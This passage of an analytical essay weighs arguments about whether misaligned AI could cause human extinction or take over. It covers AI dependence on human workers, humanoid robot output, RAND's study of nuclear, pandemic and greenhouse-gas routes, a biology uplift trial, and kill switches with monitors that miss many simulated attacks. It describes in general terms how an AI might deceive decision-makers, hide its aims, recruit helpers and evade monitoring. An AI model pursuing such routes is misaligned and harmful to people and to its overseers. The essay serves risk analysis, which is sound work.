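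Lee had written about the same problem in the comments of Understanding AI, where a reader suggested that an AI could persuade people to share what they knew. Lee replied that this knowledge is scattered across whole organisations, and that workers couldn't put some of it into words. A company would also become suspicious if a stranger kept asking its staff oddly specific questions.

That is a good reply about an AI working from outside, but an AI that a chip maker had installed to run its plants could ask workers specific questions all day as part of its job. It could also watch through cameras and compare what each worker did with what happened to the chips. In Lee's thought experiment, the experts disappear overnight, but an AI planning to get rid of them could wait until it had learned their work. So the need for tacit knowledge is a better reason to expect a delay than permanent safety.

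Chip companies' efforts to open plants in the United States come close to testing this disagreement. The companies struggle to find people with the right training, and Lee suspects the main obstacle may be the difficulty of transferring tacit knowledge. If AI helps new plants catch up with old ones much faster than they used to, Cotra is probably right about how easily AI can absorb this knowledge. Lee's argument looks better if new plants still depend on engineers flown in from Taiwan.

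### From 10,000 robots to 100 million

In the debate, Cotra used a rough figure of 10,000 humanoid robots a year for current production. Reaching 100 million a year, a little more than the number of motor vehicles the world makes, would require production to grow 10,000-fold, or about 13.3 doublings. That would take a little over thirteen years if production doubled every year, and less than seven if it doubled every six months.

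The starting figure is now too low. The research firm Counterpoint expects manufacturers to ship more than 50,000 humanoids in 2026. The table shows how long production would take to reach 100 million a year at different growth rates.

| Growth in yearly production | Starting from 10,000 | Starting from 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every six months | 6.6 years | 5.5 years |
| Triples every year | 8.4 years | 6.9 years |
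| Doubles every year | 13.3 years | 11.0 years |
| Grows by 70% a year | 17.4 years | 14.3 years |

The growth rate affects the timing much more than the starting point or the target does. If 10 million robots a year were enough, production that doubled every year would reach that target only 3.3 years sooner.

Humanoid robot production has roughly tripled in 2026. If it kept tripling every year, it would reach 100 million a year in 2033, but forecasters expect growth to slow. WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) cites the research firm Smart Analytics Global, which expects about 60,000 robots in 2026 and half a million in 2030. IDC (2026), another research firm, forecasts just over 510,000 for 2030. Those figures imply growth of about 70% a year, which would bring production to 100 million a year in about 2040. Lee would still have been too pessimistic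 about the number of robots, though perhaps not about what they could do.

Nobody knows exactly how many humanoid robots have been shipped in 2026. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives three figures for the first half of the year: 19,100 from Smart Analytics Global, more than 22,000 from Counterpoint, and more than 30,000 from a Chinese industry group that counted only Chinese manufacturers. IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026) reports that Counterpoint's total had passed 38,000 by the end of September.

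Part of the difficulty is that companies disagree about what a humanoid is. Agibot, the market leader, counts robots with a human-shaped upper body on wheels, but its rival Unitree objects to including them. Brooks had predicted that humanoids would get wheels and simple grippers and still be called humanoids. The name doesn't matter for self-sufficiency, because a wheeled robot that can replace a failed server is more useful to an AI than a two-legged one that can't.

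### What the robots are doing

Cotra and Lee mostly agree about what to watch over the next few years. Both want to know how many robots companies make and how good the robots' hands are. Lee especially stresses how much the robots cost and how easy they are to repair. Cotra also wants a map of the work people still do in the AI supply chain, and both expect that work to shrink.

Lee said that rapid growth in the number of humanoids would be a sign that he was wrong, even if the robots weren't amazing. The number has grown rapidly, but mostly outside factories. According to Counterpoint's figures for the first half of 2026, reported in El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026), 33.6% of the robots were for entertainment, 27% for research and producing data, and 19% for guiding visitors. Manufacturing accounted for 12.8% and logistics for 4.9%, or about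 3,900 robots together. Smart Analytics Global classed more than 70% as industrial or commercial, but "commercial" could include a robot that greets customers in a shop.

Lee said that dancing is fairly easy for a robot and that picking something up without crushing it is hard. So far, many of the robots sold do easy things. But more than a quarter of the humanoids sold collect data, recording movements that other robots can learn from. If Cotra is right that brains are the bottleneck, these robots are helping to remove it. Brooks would reply that movement data without touch data won't produce dexterity.

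In January, Robotics and Automation News (2026) reported Counterpoint's forecast that logistics, manufacturing and car making would account for about 72% of new humanoid robots a year by 2027. In the third quarter of 2026, most of the growth still came from parks, shops and other public places, and IT之家 reported that factory and warehouse projects were still at the proof-of-concept stage. If those three industries still account for less than 20% of new humanoids at the end of 2027, rising sales will be weak evidence against Lee.

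Price is probably not the main obstacle. TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026) reports a forecast of $1.6 billion in revenue from nearly 60,000 robots, or about $27,000 each. At that price, 100 million robots would cost $2.7 trillion, less than 3% of the world's annual economic output. Brooks, whom Wladawsky-Berger quotes, thinks the price of physical machines might eventually fall by a factor of four, but not exponentially as the price of computing has. Even without a price cut, the total would be affordable if each robot could do a person's job. But the average includes small robots for shows and laboratories, and a robot that could maintain a power station would probably cost much more.

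We can learn almost nothing about repairs from sales figures. In Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026), Agibot said that building a prototype, mass-producing it and maintaining it for years were "entirely separate challenges", which is very close to Lee's view. The company had built 20,000 humanoids by September, but to judge Lee's argument we would also need to know how many still worked, how many hours they ran between breakdowns, and who fixed them.

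### How many people an AI would need

Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them, and Lee agrees. She wants someone to go through the whole supply chain, from mines to data centres, count the people AI can't do without, and repeat the count as automation spreads. She is more interested in when the number falls to a few thousand than in when it reaches zero, because by then a small group of people who had been threatened, or who wanted to help, could keep the AI running.

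Suppose an AI would need 30 million workers today. To support them, it would need something like a country, with food, medicine and police, and the workers could bring it down by striking. If automation removed 99% of the work, it would need 300,000 people. If automation removed 99.99%, it would need only 3,000, or about one in every 2.7 million people alive today. An AI might be able to find that many volunteers or hold that many people captive.

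Lee thinks this arithmetic underestimates how many people the AI would need, because the leftover work is spread around the world. If a mine in Chile needs a person for one hour a week, someone has to be there, and that person can't also be connecting a cable under a building in Taiwan. He doesn't know whether the real minimum is millions or hundreds of millions, but he is confident that it is far more than a few thousand. An AI could reduce the number by moving its industry to fewer places, except for the mines, which have to be where the ore is.

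Even a workforce of thirty million is less than 0.4% of the world's population, so an AI could in principle kill more than 99% of humanity and keep its workforce, provided it could keep those workers fed. An AI's dependence on people is therefore a good argument against early extinction but a much weaker one against a catastrophe. In RAND's study of extinction, too, the AI must be able to keep running after its human maintainers are gone.

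It is weaker still against a takeover. Cotra points out that an AI could rule the world while people still did essential physical work. Human rulers have always depended on the labour of the people they ruled. Lee partly agrees. He thinks an AI could in theory run a whole society a decade or more before robots can replace people, by making the decisions and telling workers what to do through earpieces. He hopes people wouldn't put up with it. They would have the power to stop it, but only if enough of them acted together, and an AI that controlled their food and electricity could make them suffer greatly for trying.

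People could also choose to keep AI dependent on them. One of Lee's readers at Understanding AI suggested banning robots dexterous enough to repair power lines and servers. Another suggested allowing them only if an on-site operator controlled them. The first replied that inspectors can check a robot's dexterity more easily than they can find a hidden internet connection. Either rule would have to apply almost everywhere, and a ban would mean giving up much useful work. A ban would also need China's agreement, since Chinese companies made more than 97% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, according to Smart Analytics Global.

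## RAND's study of three ways AI might cause human extinction

An AI that needs human workers has a reason to keep some people alive, but that reason might not apply if the AI stopped needing them or didn't care about its own survival. To cause extinction, it would still have to kill all of the roughly eight billion people on Earth, including those on remote islands. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a May 2025 report by RAND researchers Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon, examines whether an AI could do this.

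According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the heads of the three leading AI companies had already signed a statement in May 2023 that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Vermeer proposed the project as a sceptic. He wrote in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that pandemics and nuclear war seemed much more real to him than AI doom. Lathrop and Moon had both worked on RAND's assessment of global catastrophes (2024), Lathrop on AI and Moon on nuclear war.

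### A hypothesis to refute

The team hypothesized that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They tried to disprove this by choosing three dangers that people commonly call existential (nuclear war, pandemics and climate change) and working out how an AI might exploit each one and what obstacles it would face. They considered only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try. They also doubted that forecasts of the probability of extinction were much use for making policy.

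RAND's study counted only the death of everyone as extinction. People had warned of extinction, and Vermeer thought that taking them seriously meant testing that outcome rather than a milder one. This makes the study clearer than most writing on the subject, but many worried people have something broader in mind. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites, just over half gave at least a 10% chance to extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so we can't tell how many had the death of everyone in mind. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) found the same ambiguity in "p(doom)", shorthand for someone's estimate of the chance of an AI disaster.

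The word "conclusively" also makes the hypothesis hard to refute, since a scenario that might work would not refute it. Failing to refute it would therefore be weak evidence of safety. The team's reasoning about the three cases is more useful than the verdict on the hypothesis.

### Nuclear war

Nine countries together have more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. Vermeer and colleagues considered three ways an AI might use them or get people to use them. A government might give the AI a role in launch decisions, the AI might deceive the people who make those decisions, or it might gain control of the systems without permission. The team concluded that none of these was a plausible way to cause extinction, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the report at length.

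Even an AI that could launch every warhead would probably leave survivors. To kill eight billion people directly, each of the 12,000 warheads would have to kill about 670,000, and most places have far too few people for that. The indirect effects would kill many more, but the RAND team expected some people to survive those too. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland.

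This conclusion depends on the size of today's arsenals. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a catastrophic nuclear winter is unlikely even after a full-scale war with current weapons, but would be much more likely if arsenals were orders of magnitude bigger. Countries with the robot economy that Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine could build far more warheads than they have now, so the danger from nuclear war could grow.

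### Pandemics and the number of survivors

The team took pandemics more seriously. They thought someone could probably, in principle, design a disease that killed almost everyone it infected, but the disease would still have to reach everyone. Vermeer gives the example of a pathogen that kills 99.99% of people, which would leave 800,000 out of eight billion alive. He thinks a few thousand people would be enough to eventually revive the species.

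His example assumes that everybody catches the disease. The table shows what happens if one person in a thousand avoids it.

| Share of infected people who die | Survivors if everyone is infected | Survivors if 1 in 1,000 avoids infection |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 80 million | 88 million |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | 8.8 million |
| 99.9999% | 8,000 | 8 million |

Once a disease is extremely deadly, nearly all the survivors are people it never reached, so making it deadlier hardly changes their number. This is why the team's analysis identifies isolated communities as the main obstacle to extinction. Some communities are already isolated, and Vermeer expects others to isolate themselves as soon as they see what is happening.

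Even 800,000 survivors might not be enough to continue the species, though, because they would have to find one another. If they were spread evenly across the population, a city of a million people would have 100 survivors and a town of 10,000 would have one, and they would probably have no electricity or transport. A few thousand people living together on an island might have a better chance than 800,000 scattered at random.

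To cause extinction, the AI would have to find these communities and kill the people in them. Suppose there are 1,000 communities that could each carry on the species, and the AI has a 99% chance of destroying any one of them. If the attempts are independent, its chance of destroying all 1,000 is about 1 in 23,000. The real chance would be higher, because an approach that worked against one community might work against many, but the example shows how much being spread out protects people.

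The AI would also have to do this while the society that supported it was collapsing. The team expected the infrastructure AI depends on would almost certainly shut down once enough people had died. By then the AI would need robots that could do a wide range of physical work, because its human helpers would be dying too. The team couldn't determine whether a pandemic was a likely route to extinction, but couldn't rule it out. In a separate trial, other researchers have since tested how much AI helps novices with the laboratory work.

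### Deliberate warming

The team thinks ordinary climate change would not cause extinction, even if an AI accelerated it, because people would move to places that were still habitable, including the poles. But some gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer writes that a few hundred megatons of them would leave nowhere on Earth for people to live. That is less than the mass of plastic the world makes in a year.

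Vermeer and colleagues called this a true extinction threat and a potential refutation of their hypothesis. They hesitated because they couldn't see what AI would contribute, since a hostile government could in principle attempt the same thing without it. An AI would have to organise chemical production on a huge scale, for example ten million tons a year to reach 300 megatons in thirty years, and hide the purpose from people throughout.

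Timothy Lee's objection to the idea of secret robot factories also applies here, at least until companies let AI run the chemical plants and stop checking what leaves them.

The team also considered an attacker who combined several methods. No single method would then have to kill everyone, so obstacles that would stop each one separately might not stop the combination.

### The four conditions

Vermeer and colleagues concluded that an AI would fail to cause extinction unless it met four conditions:

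1. It has the objective of causing extinction.
2. It controls the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants.
3. It can persuade or deceive people into helping, and can avoid detection for long enough to succeed.
4. It can survive and operate without people to maintain it.

Vermeer still thinks extinction is possible. He says someone could plausibly create an AI with all four characteristics, perhaps without intending to, and notes that developers are already trying to make AI more autonomous.

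Cotra and Lee debated the fourth condition. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of arguments about AI risk, describes one speaker who expects AI to become superintelligent before it can maintain itself, so that a collapse between those two points would end the AI and leave some people alive.

But not every scenario requires the AI to survive without people. According to The Sociable, the team thought that to cause extinction by warming, an AI would need at least the objective, the ability to organise the manufacturing, and the ability to hide what it was doing. Survival without people isn't on that list, presumably because gases that last for centuries would keep heating the planet after the AI had stopped running. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes the general point that a single action can start a process that continues without the AI. So the need to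 survive without people is a good reason to doubt plans that require the AI to hunt down survivors, but not plans that would run to completion by themselves.

The team also found it reassuring that these threats would probably unfold slowly enough for people to notice and respond. That is plausible for warming, because production alone would take years. A pandemic would be slow only in reaching the last communities. Its first wave could kill billions of people within months, leaving the survivors with very few resources to organise a response. The extra time therefore helps to prevent extinction much more than it helps to prevent a catastrophe. It also helps only if governments have effective measures to take, and RAND later studied emergency measures against an AI that had spread around the world.

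### The Existential Risk Observatory's reply

A month after the report, the Existential Risk Observatory replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, asking why an advanced AI would limit itself to the three methods the team had considered. One reader answered that the Observatory should have given an example of another method. Yudkowsky makes the same argument as the Observatory about his nanotechnology scenario.

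The Observatory's other, better argument is that people who seize power rarely do it by killing everyone in the territory they want. They show enough strength to make resistance seem pointless. Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people and was followed by the surrender of the Netherlands, a country of nine million. An AI that gained control of the world in a similar way could cause extinction later, by any means and over any length of time. The Observatory thinks RAND tested the wrong order of events, because RAND looked for an AI that kills everyone to gain control, when an AI could gain control first.

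A reader objected that this changed the question, since RAND had deliberately limited its study to methods of causing extinction. But the Observatory is still describing extinction, only by a less direct method. An AI that already ruled people could order some of them to kill others, and it wouldn't have to hurry.

The 1,000 isolated communities would be safe if the AI had to finish quickly, but not if it could keep looking. Suppose an AI with lasting control has only a 10% chance each year of finding and destroying any given community. After fifty years, about five would be left on average, and after a century there would be about a 97% chance that none were left.

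Gaining control first would also make RAND's four conditions easier to meet, because the AI would no longer have to meet them all at once.

| Condition | AI attacks while people are in charge | AI already has lasting control |
|---|---|---|
| Objective of causing extinction | Necessary in the team's three cases | Unnecessary if people die as a side effect of what the AI does |
| Control of physical systems | The AI has to seize them | The AI has them already |
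| Human help and concealment | Necessary until it is too late to stop the AI | People may obey openly, so there is less to hide |
| Survival without people | Necessary before too many workers die, if the plan needs follow-up | The AI can use human labour to build what it needs |

The reply shows that RAND left out an important route, but does much less to show that an AI could take it. Rotterdam is a weak example because German troops had already invaded the Netherlands when the bombs fell, and they then occupied it. An AI would need soldiers, robots or loyal human supporters to do the same. The occupation also ended after five years because other countries had kept fighting. An AI would have to subdue every country that could resist it, but if it did, no foreign army would be left to liberate anyone.

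The Observatory suggests that an AI could manipulate people through the media and hire them with money it had stolen. Both are possible, but the objections about human countermeasures apply to them. The Observatory also admits that its scenario is speculative and that calculations would do little to prove or disprove it. Axios reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged today's systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control.

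### Whether extinction would follow a takeover

The Observatory says only that an AI in control could cause extinction if it wanted to. In his notes for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that a takeover by misaligned AI would lead to extinction about 25% of the time, counting only extinctions that the takeover causes within 300 years.

Most of that 25% comes from industry. Greenblatt thinks AI-run factories could destroy the conditions people need to live, for example by boiling the oceans, even if the AI didn't want to kill anyone. This conflicts with RAND's conclusion that extinction is implausible unless someone deliberately tries to cause it. But RAND's team considered attacks on a world that people still ran, so both could be right about their own cases. Levin thinks people would fight back before industry killed them, unless they lost all their power almost instantly.

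Greenblatt expects people to survive mainly because keeping them alive would take very little of an AI's time and resources. He thinks it would probably delay the AI's expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach in space. An AI that cared about people even slightly might therefore spare them, and he gives about an 85% chance that it would have some small motive of this kind. A commenter put the chance at no more than 10 to 15%, partly because he thought that developers who managed to make an AI care about people at all would probably have prevented the takeover.

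The disagreement is about what an AI would want, which RAND's team set aside. The Observatory praised the team for concentrating on capabilities, but the extinction scenario it proposes depends on the AI's motives once the AI is in control. Analyzing warheads or diseases can't settle whether that AI would spare people.

We can combine Greenblatt's estimate with Carlsmith's to get a rough chance of extinction. Carlsmith gave a 5.4% chance that misaligned AI permanently disempowers nearly everyone by 2070. If a quarter of those cases end in extinction, the chance of extinction by this route is about 1.4%. Both inputs are guesses, but the result falls within the 0 to 10% range by 2100 that Vermeer says forecasters often give.

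### Catastrophes that leave survivors

RAND's argument about dispersed populations hardly counts against a catastrophe short of extinction, which would also require only two of the four conditions. An AI that killed half of humanity wouldn't need the objective of causing extinction or the ability to run forever without human workers. It would still have to control something dangerous and avoid being stopped, so a critic who wants to rule out a catastrophe has to show that an AI couldn't do both.

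The RAND team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, but that does not rule out a catastrophe. Vermeer says an AI-initiated nuclear war would be "cataclysmic". According to the Observatory, the report describes three ways an AI might start one and treats two of them as serious risks: deceiving decision-makers and gaining unauthorised control.

Greenblatt expects about half of all people to die if misaligned AI takes over. Even in the cases where humanity survives, he expects about 35% to die, which would be 2.8 billion people.

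Survivors might also die out later. Vermeer and colleagues warned that a much smaller population would be less able to withstand the next natural disaster, and that the risk of extinction could be high even if enough people survived at first to continue the species. For example, if a group of survivors needed 200 years to rebuild and had a 0.5% chance of dying out each year, it would have about a 37% chance of surviving long enough. The team argued that nuclear war would fall short of extinction partly because some people would probably survive. This risk undermines that reason, because the war would still have caused extinction if the survivors' descendants died out a century later.

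Vermeer opposes shutting down AI development. He argues that people care a great deal about its benefits and shouldn't give them up to avoid an extinction that is possible but highly uncertain. But a disaster that kills three billion people should also be weighed against those benefits, and his study wasn't designed to estimate the chance of one. His other recommendations are easier to accept. He wants fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the most powerful greenhouse gases, better surveillance for pandemics and more research on AI safety. All but the last would also help against human attackers, and better pandemic surveillance would help against natural diseases too.

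## A laboratory trial of whether AI advice replaces practical skill

RAND's team couldn't rule out a pandemic as a route to extinction, but making a virus takes laboratory work, and until robots can do that work, an AI would need a person to do it. If good advice could make up for that person's inexperience, an AI could use almost anyone willing to help. Otherwise it would need a trained biologist, who would be harder to recruit and more likely to recognise what the work was for.

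Researchers use "uplift" to mean the improvement in a person's performance that comes from AI help. They mostly study it out of concern about human terrorists, but a misaligned AI with an unskilled helper would also be limited by the helper's lack of practical skill. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report the largest test of uplift in a real laboratory so far. Two earlier laboratory trials listed in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) had only eight and ten participants.

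### 153 novices and eight weeks

Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, so a large difference in their results would probably be due to the AI.

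The participants worked through 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. The AI group could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Hong and colleagues set five tasks, but not everyone attempted them all, partly because participants had to grow cells successfully before trying to produce a virus. Three of the tasks, called the core sequence, represented the main stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using low-risk materials. The staff provided a fully equipped laboratory and told participants what to achieve, but not how. The scientists who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

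Four people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily produce. The table gives the success rates for each task from *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial.

| Task | AI and internet | Internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small amounts of liquid | 82% | 78% |
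| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a low-risk virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant. The difference in growing cells came closest to significance, and the AI group also managed that task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group than of the other group completed each of 21 steps. The AI seems to have helped people start and get further, but few people in either group reached the end.

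### What the trial could have missed

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that pooled the results from all five tasks. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% chance the true multiplier lies in that range.

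Suppose 20% of novices can complete a task using only the internet. The statistical model's best estimate is that 28% could do it with AI, with an interval from about 15% to 52%. So AI might have slightly lowered novices' success rate or more than doubled it. A fivefold improvement looks very unlikely for the AI models and novices in the trial. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had planned.

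The researchers designed the trial expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core sequence. With 150 people, they would have had about a 90% chance of detecting a gap that large. But only 6.6% of the internet group finished, and two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. With so few people finishing, the trial could easily miss a smaller gap. If AI had really raised the success rate to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect, and a 73% chance if AI had raised it to about 17%.

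Experts had expected AI to help much more. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists before the results came out. The median forecast was that 12% would finish without AI and 27% with it. The virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%.

The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 or did $1 trillion of damage. Their median fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after they learned the results. They put the chance at 1.3% if a future trial found that half of novices with AI succeeded, and at 0.3% if only 5% did. In their view, then, a tenfold rise in success would make an outbreak about four times as likely. That makes sense if attackers face other obstacles too. The estimate also includes laboratory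 accidents, which can happen without a novice using AI.

### Unskilled hands or bad advice

Tacit knowledge, which Timothy Lee also expects to keep AI dependent on chip workers, may explain the result. Some of the evidence supports this explanation. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show people what to do with their hands. The AI group also lost confidence in the AI's help as the weeks went on.

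But the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong", Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told the Hindustan Times in *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans worked out how much this mattered in the DNA task, which participants had to plan on a computer before starting laboratory work.

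According to the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group had requested the right materials, but only 12 completed the task. Most of them therefore seemed to have had a good plan but failed at the practical work. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the participants' notebooks and found that only 29 people had used a workable plan in their final attempt. The success rate among people with a workable plan was therefore 41%, not 21%.

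If all 60 people who requested any materials had used a workable plan, and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who found good plans may also have been better at the practical work. More than half of those with a workable plan still failed, so practical skill mattered too. But Rodriguez and colleagues, in a joint reanalysis by RAND and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. To the extent that bad advice held participants back, newer models have already reduced the problem.

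The practical skills vary a lot in difficulty. Jia, Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, estimate that someone without a supervisor can learn basic manual techniques in weeks, but that learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. The trial's results fit this fairly well. Hong and colleagues had expected novices to struggle with growing cells, because people usually learn it from a mentor. More than half of the internet group managed it, though very few people in the trial managed everything.

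AI helps novices much more when the work stays on a screen. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Even there, novices didn't get all the help the AI could give. Hindustan Times reports that novices with AI scored 28% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, while the latest models scored 55% to 61% by themselves. Part of the gap arose because the novices had older models, but novices also don't know what to ask or which answers to distrust. A misaligned AI that wanted its helper to succeed would offer guidance without being asked.

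### Newer models and trained people

Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes a trial in which novices only wrote plans. The trial was too small to give a statistically significant result. The company's laboratory trials are still at an early stage.

In June 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of its model Claude Mythos 5. The company treats the model as able to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons, though it says it can't be fully confident about this. It judged that the model could not replace the world-leading specialists needed to develop new weapons, but found this much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers by speeding up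 expert teams and materially improving their chances of success.

Part of the evidence came from five three-person teams that used the model to plan a biological catastrophe. Each team had a PhD biologist, a person with operational expertise and a skilled AI user. The teams reported moderate to high uplift on most parts of the plan, but less on obtaining and producing the agent. Every plan had critical gaps.

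In a more benign exercise, six pairs, each with one biologist and one AI expert, planned how to protect a crop from disease. Two of the three pairs with a general biologist outperformed all three pairs with a specialist. This suggests that AI can make up for missing specialist knowledge, but this result would happen by chance one time in five if all six pairs were equally good.

These exercises produced plans, not laboratory results, so they don't show that newer models have overcome the bottleneck that Hong and colleagues tested. Anthropic was also judging its own product, and it is hard to say which way that would bias the company, since finding a model dangerous also makes it look impressive. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, the model for general use still has extra safeguards on biology. These safeguards make it harder for people to misuse the model,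 but they do much less to stop a misaligned AI from using knowledge it already has.

Anthropic's findings about trained teams challenge sceptics more than any evidence about novices does. A working biologist already has practical skills, so the AI only has to supply knowledge, which it is good at. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that experts could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields, which a trial that recruits only novices can't measure.

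### An AI that directs the laboratory

An AI with money could also hire trained staff or rent an automated laboratory, as the superintelligence in Yudkowsky's scenario does when it orders molecules from companies. It would then need to be good at choosing experiments rather than at teaching beginners.

In the Ginkgo project, GPT-5 designed experiments for an automated laboratory, which shows that this approach can work on a narrow problem. But Buntz (2026), in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, reports that people chose the problem and set limits on GPT-5's work. The largest improvement came after the team gave GPT-5 access to the internet and data analysis tools. The team improved some of the ingredients at the same time, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the AI.

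Current systems are worse at deciding what to do next in real research. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, gave AI agents the records of 20 real laboratory decisions and asked them to choose the next step. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did best, but each met only about 41% of the grading criteria. The criteria reflected what the laboratory had decided, so an agent could lose marks for a sensible alternative. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well, and one-sentence hints showed that they often had the knowledge they needed. Better training might quickly fix their weakness in choosing the next step.

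Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that found researchers using AI heavily but getting less help from it in the laboratory. This is some evidence that physical work is a bottleneck even for professionals.

### What sceptics can infer, and what to measure next

Sceptics can fairly cite the trial against the claim that a chatbot can turn anyone into a virologist. In mid-2025, chatbots didn't do that even for people who were given a laboratory and used models without safety filters. A real project would have been harder, because the participants didn't have to obtain their own materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one process.

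The trial doesn't show that AI gives no help, or that today's models would do as badly. A low success rate also gives limited protection against an AI with many helpers. If each novice had a 5.2% chance of completing the core sequence, there would be about a 66% chance that at least one of twenty working separately would complete it. But each of them would need a laboratory, and any of them could go to the police.

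Because the completion rate is low, a new trial would need more than 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10%. Smaller groups would be enough if people had more time or if the trial focused on stages that about half of them reach. The trial should also record separately whether each plan was workable and whether the person carried it out correctly. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a test of how well AI interprets raw experimental data, but such a test can't show whether a person following the AI's advice would get the experiment to work.

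The participants would also need more practice with AI. Those in Hong and colleagues' trial had four hours of training, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture. To learn more about misaligned AI, researchers could add a group in which the AI takes the lead, watching through a camera and telling the person what to do. They could also include people with some laboratory training. If neither change helped much, sceptics would have far better evidence than they have now.

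Luca Righetti, who co-authored the trial, writes for METR (2026) that researchers should ideally run such trials every six months, since four new frontier models came out while this one was running. The trial cost $1.9 million, but he thinks a shortage of people who can run these trials is a bigger obstacle than money. Trials with teams of experts would be even harder, because experts are hard to recruit and success at novel research is hard to define.

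The forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected only 7% of novices with AI to complete the core sequence in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. They made those forecasts before Rodriguez and colleagues showed how often participants had been working from a bad plan, so a much higher success rate would be less surprising now.

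## Emergency measures against an AI spread across the world

An AI with a skilled helper in a laboratory would have to keep running until the work was done, and many people expect that someone would switch it off first. President Trump has said that people will "always have something to stop them", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). In an earlier TED talk, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that shutting a system down isn't easy once people depend on it, and asked where the off switch to the internet was, according to IBTimes UK's *AI expert Nick Bostrom*.

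Trump is probably picturing a misaligned AI that runs in a data centre everyone can find, with an owner who wants to stop it. Bostrom is probably picturing copies of the AI running in many countries, on computers whose owners may not know they are there. An off switch is a reasonable answer to the first situation but a much weaker one to the second.

### An AI in a known place

Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) points out that ordinary AI systems such as Claude and ChatGPT already run across several data centres. But their owners know which ones, and are building procedures for stopping a system quickly. At OpenAI, an AI monitor alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous, and they must pause the agent unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The software company MuleSoft sells a product that can halt one request, one agent or a customer's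 entire account.

These procedures work only if somebody notices the problem, and for a company that controls its own computers, that is harder than switching the AI off. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials. The monitoring caught eight of the attacks every time, 12 only sometimes, and 20 never.

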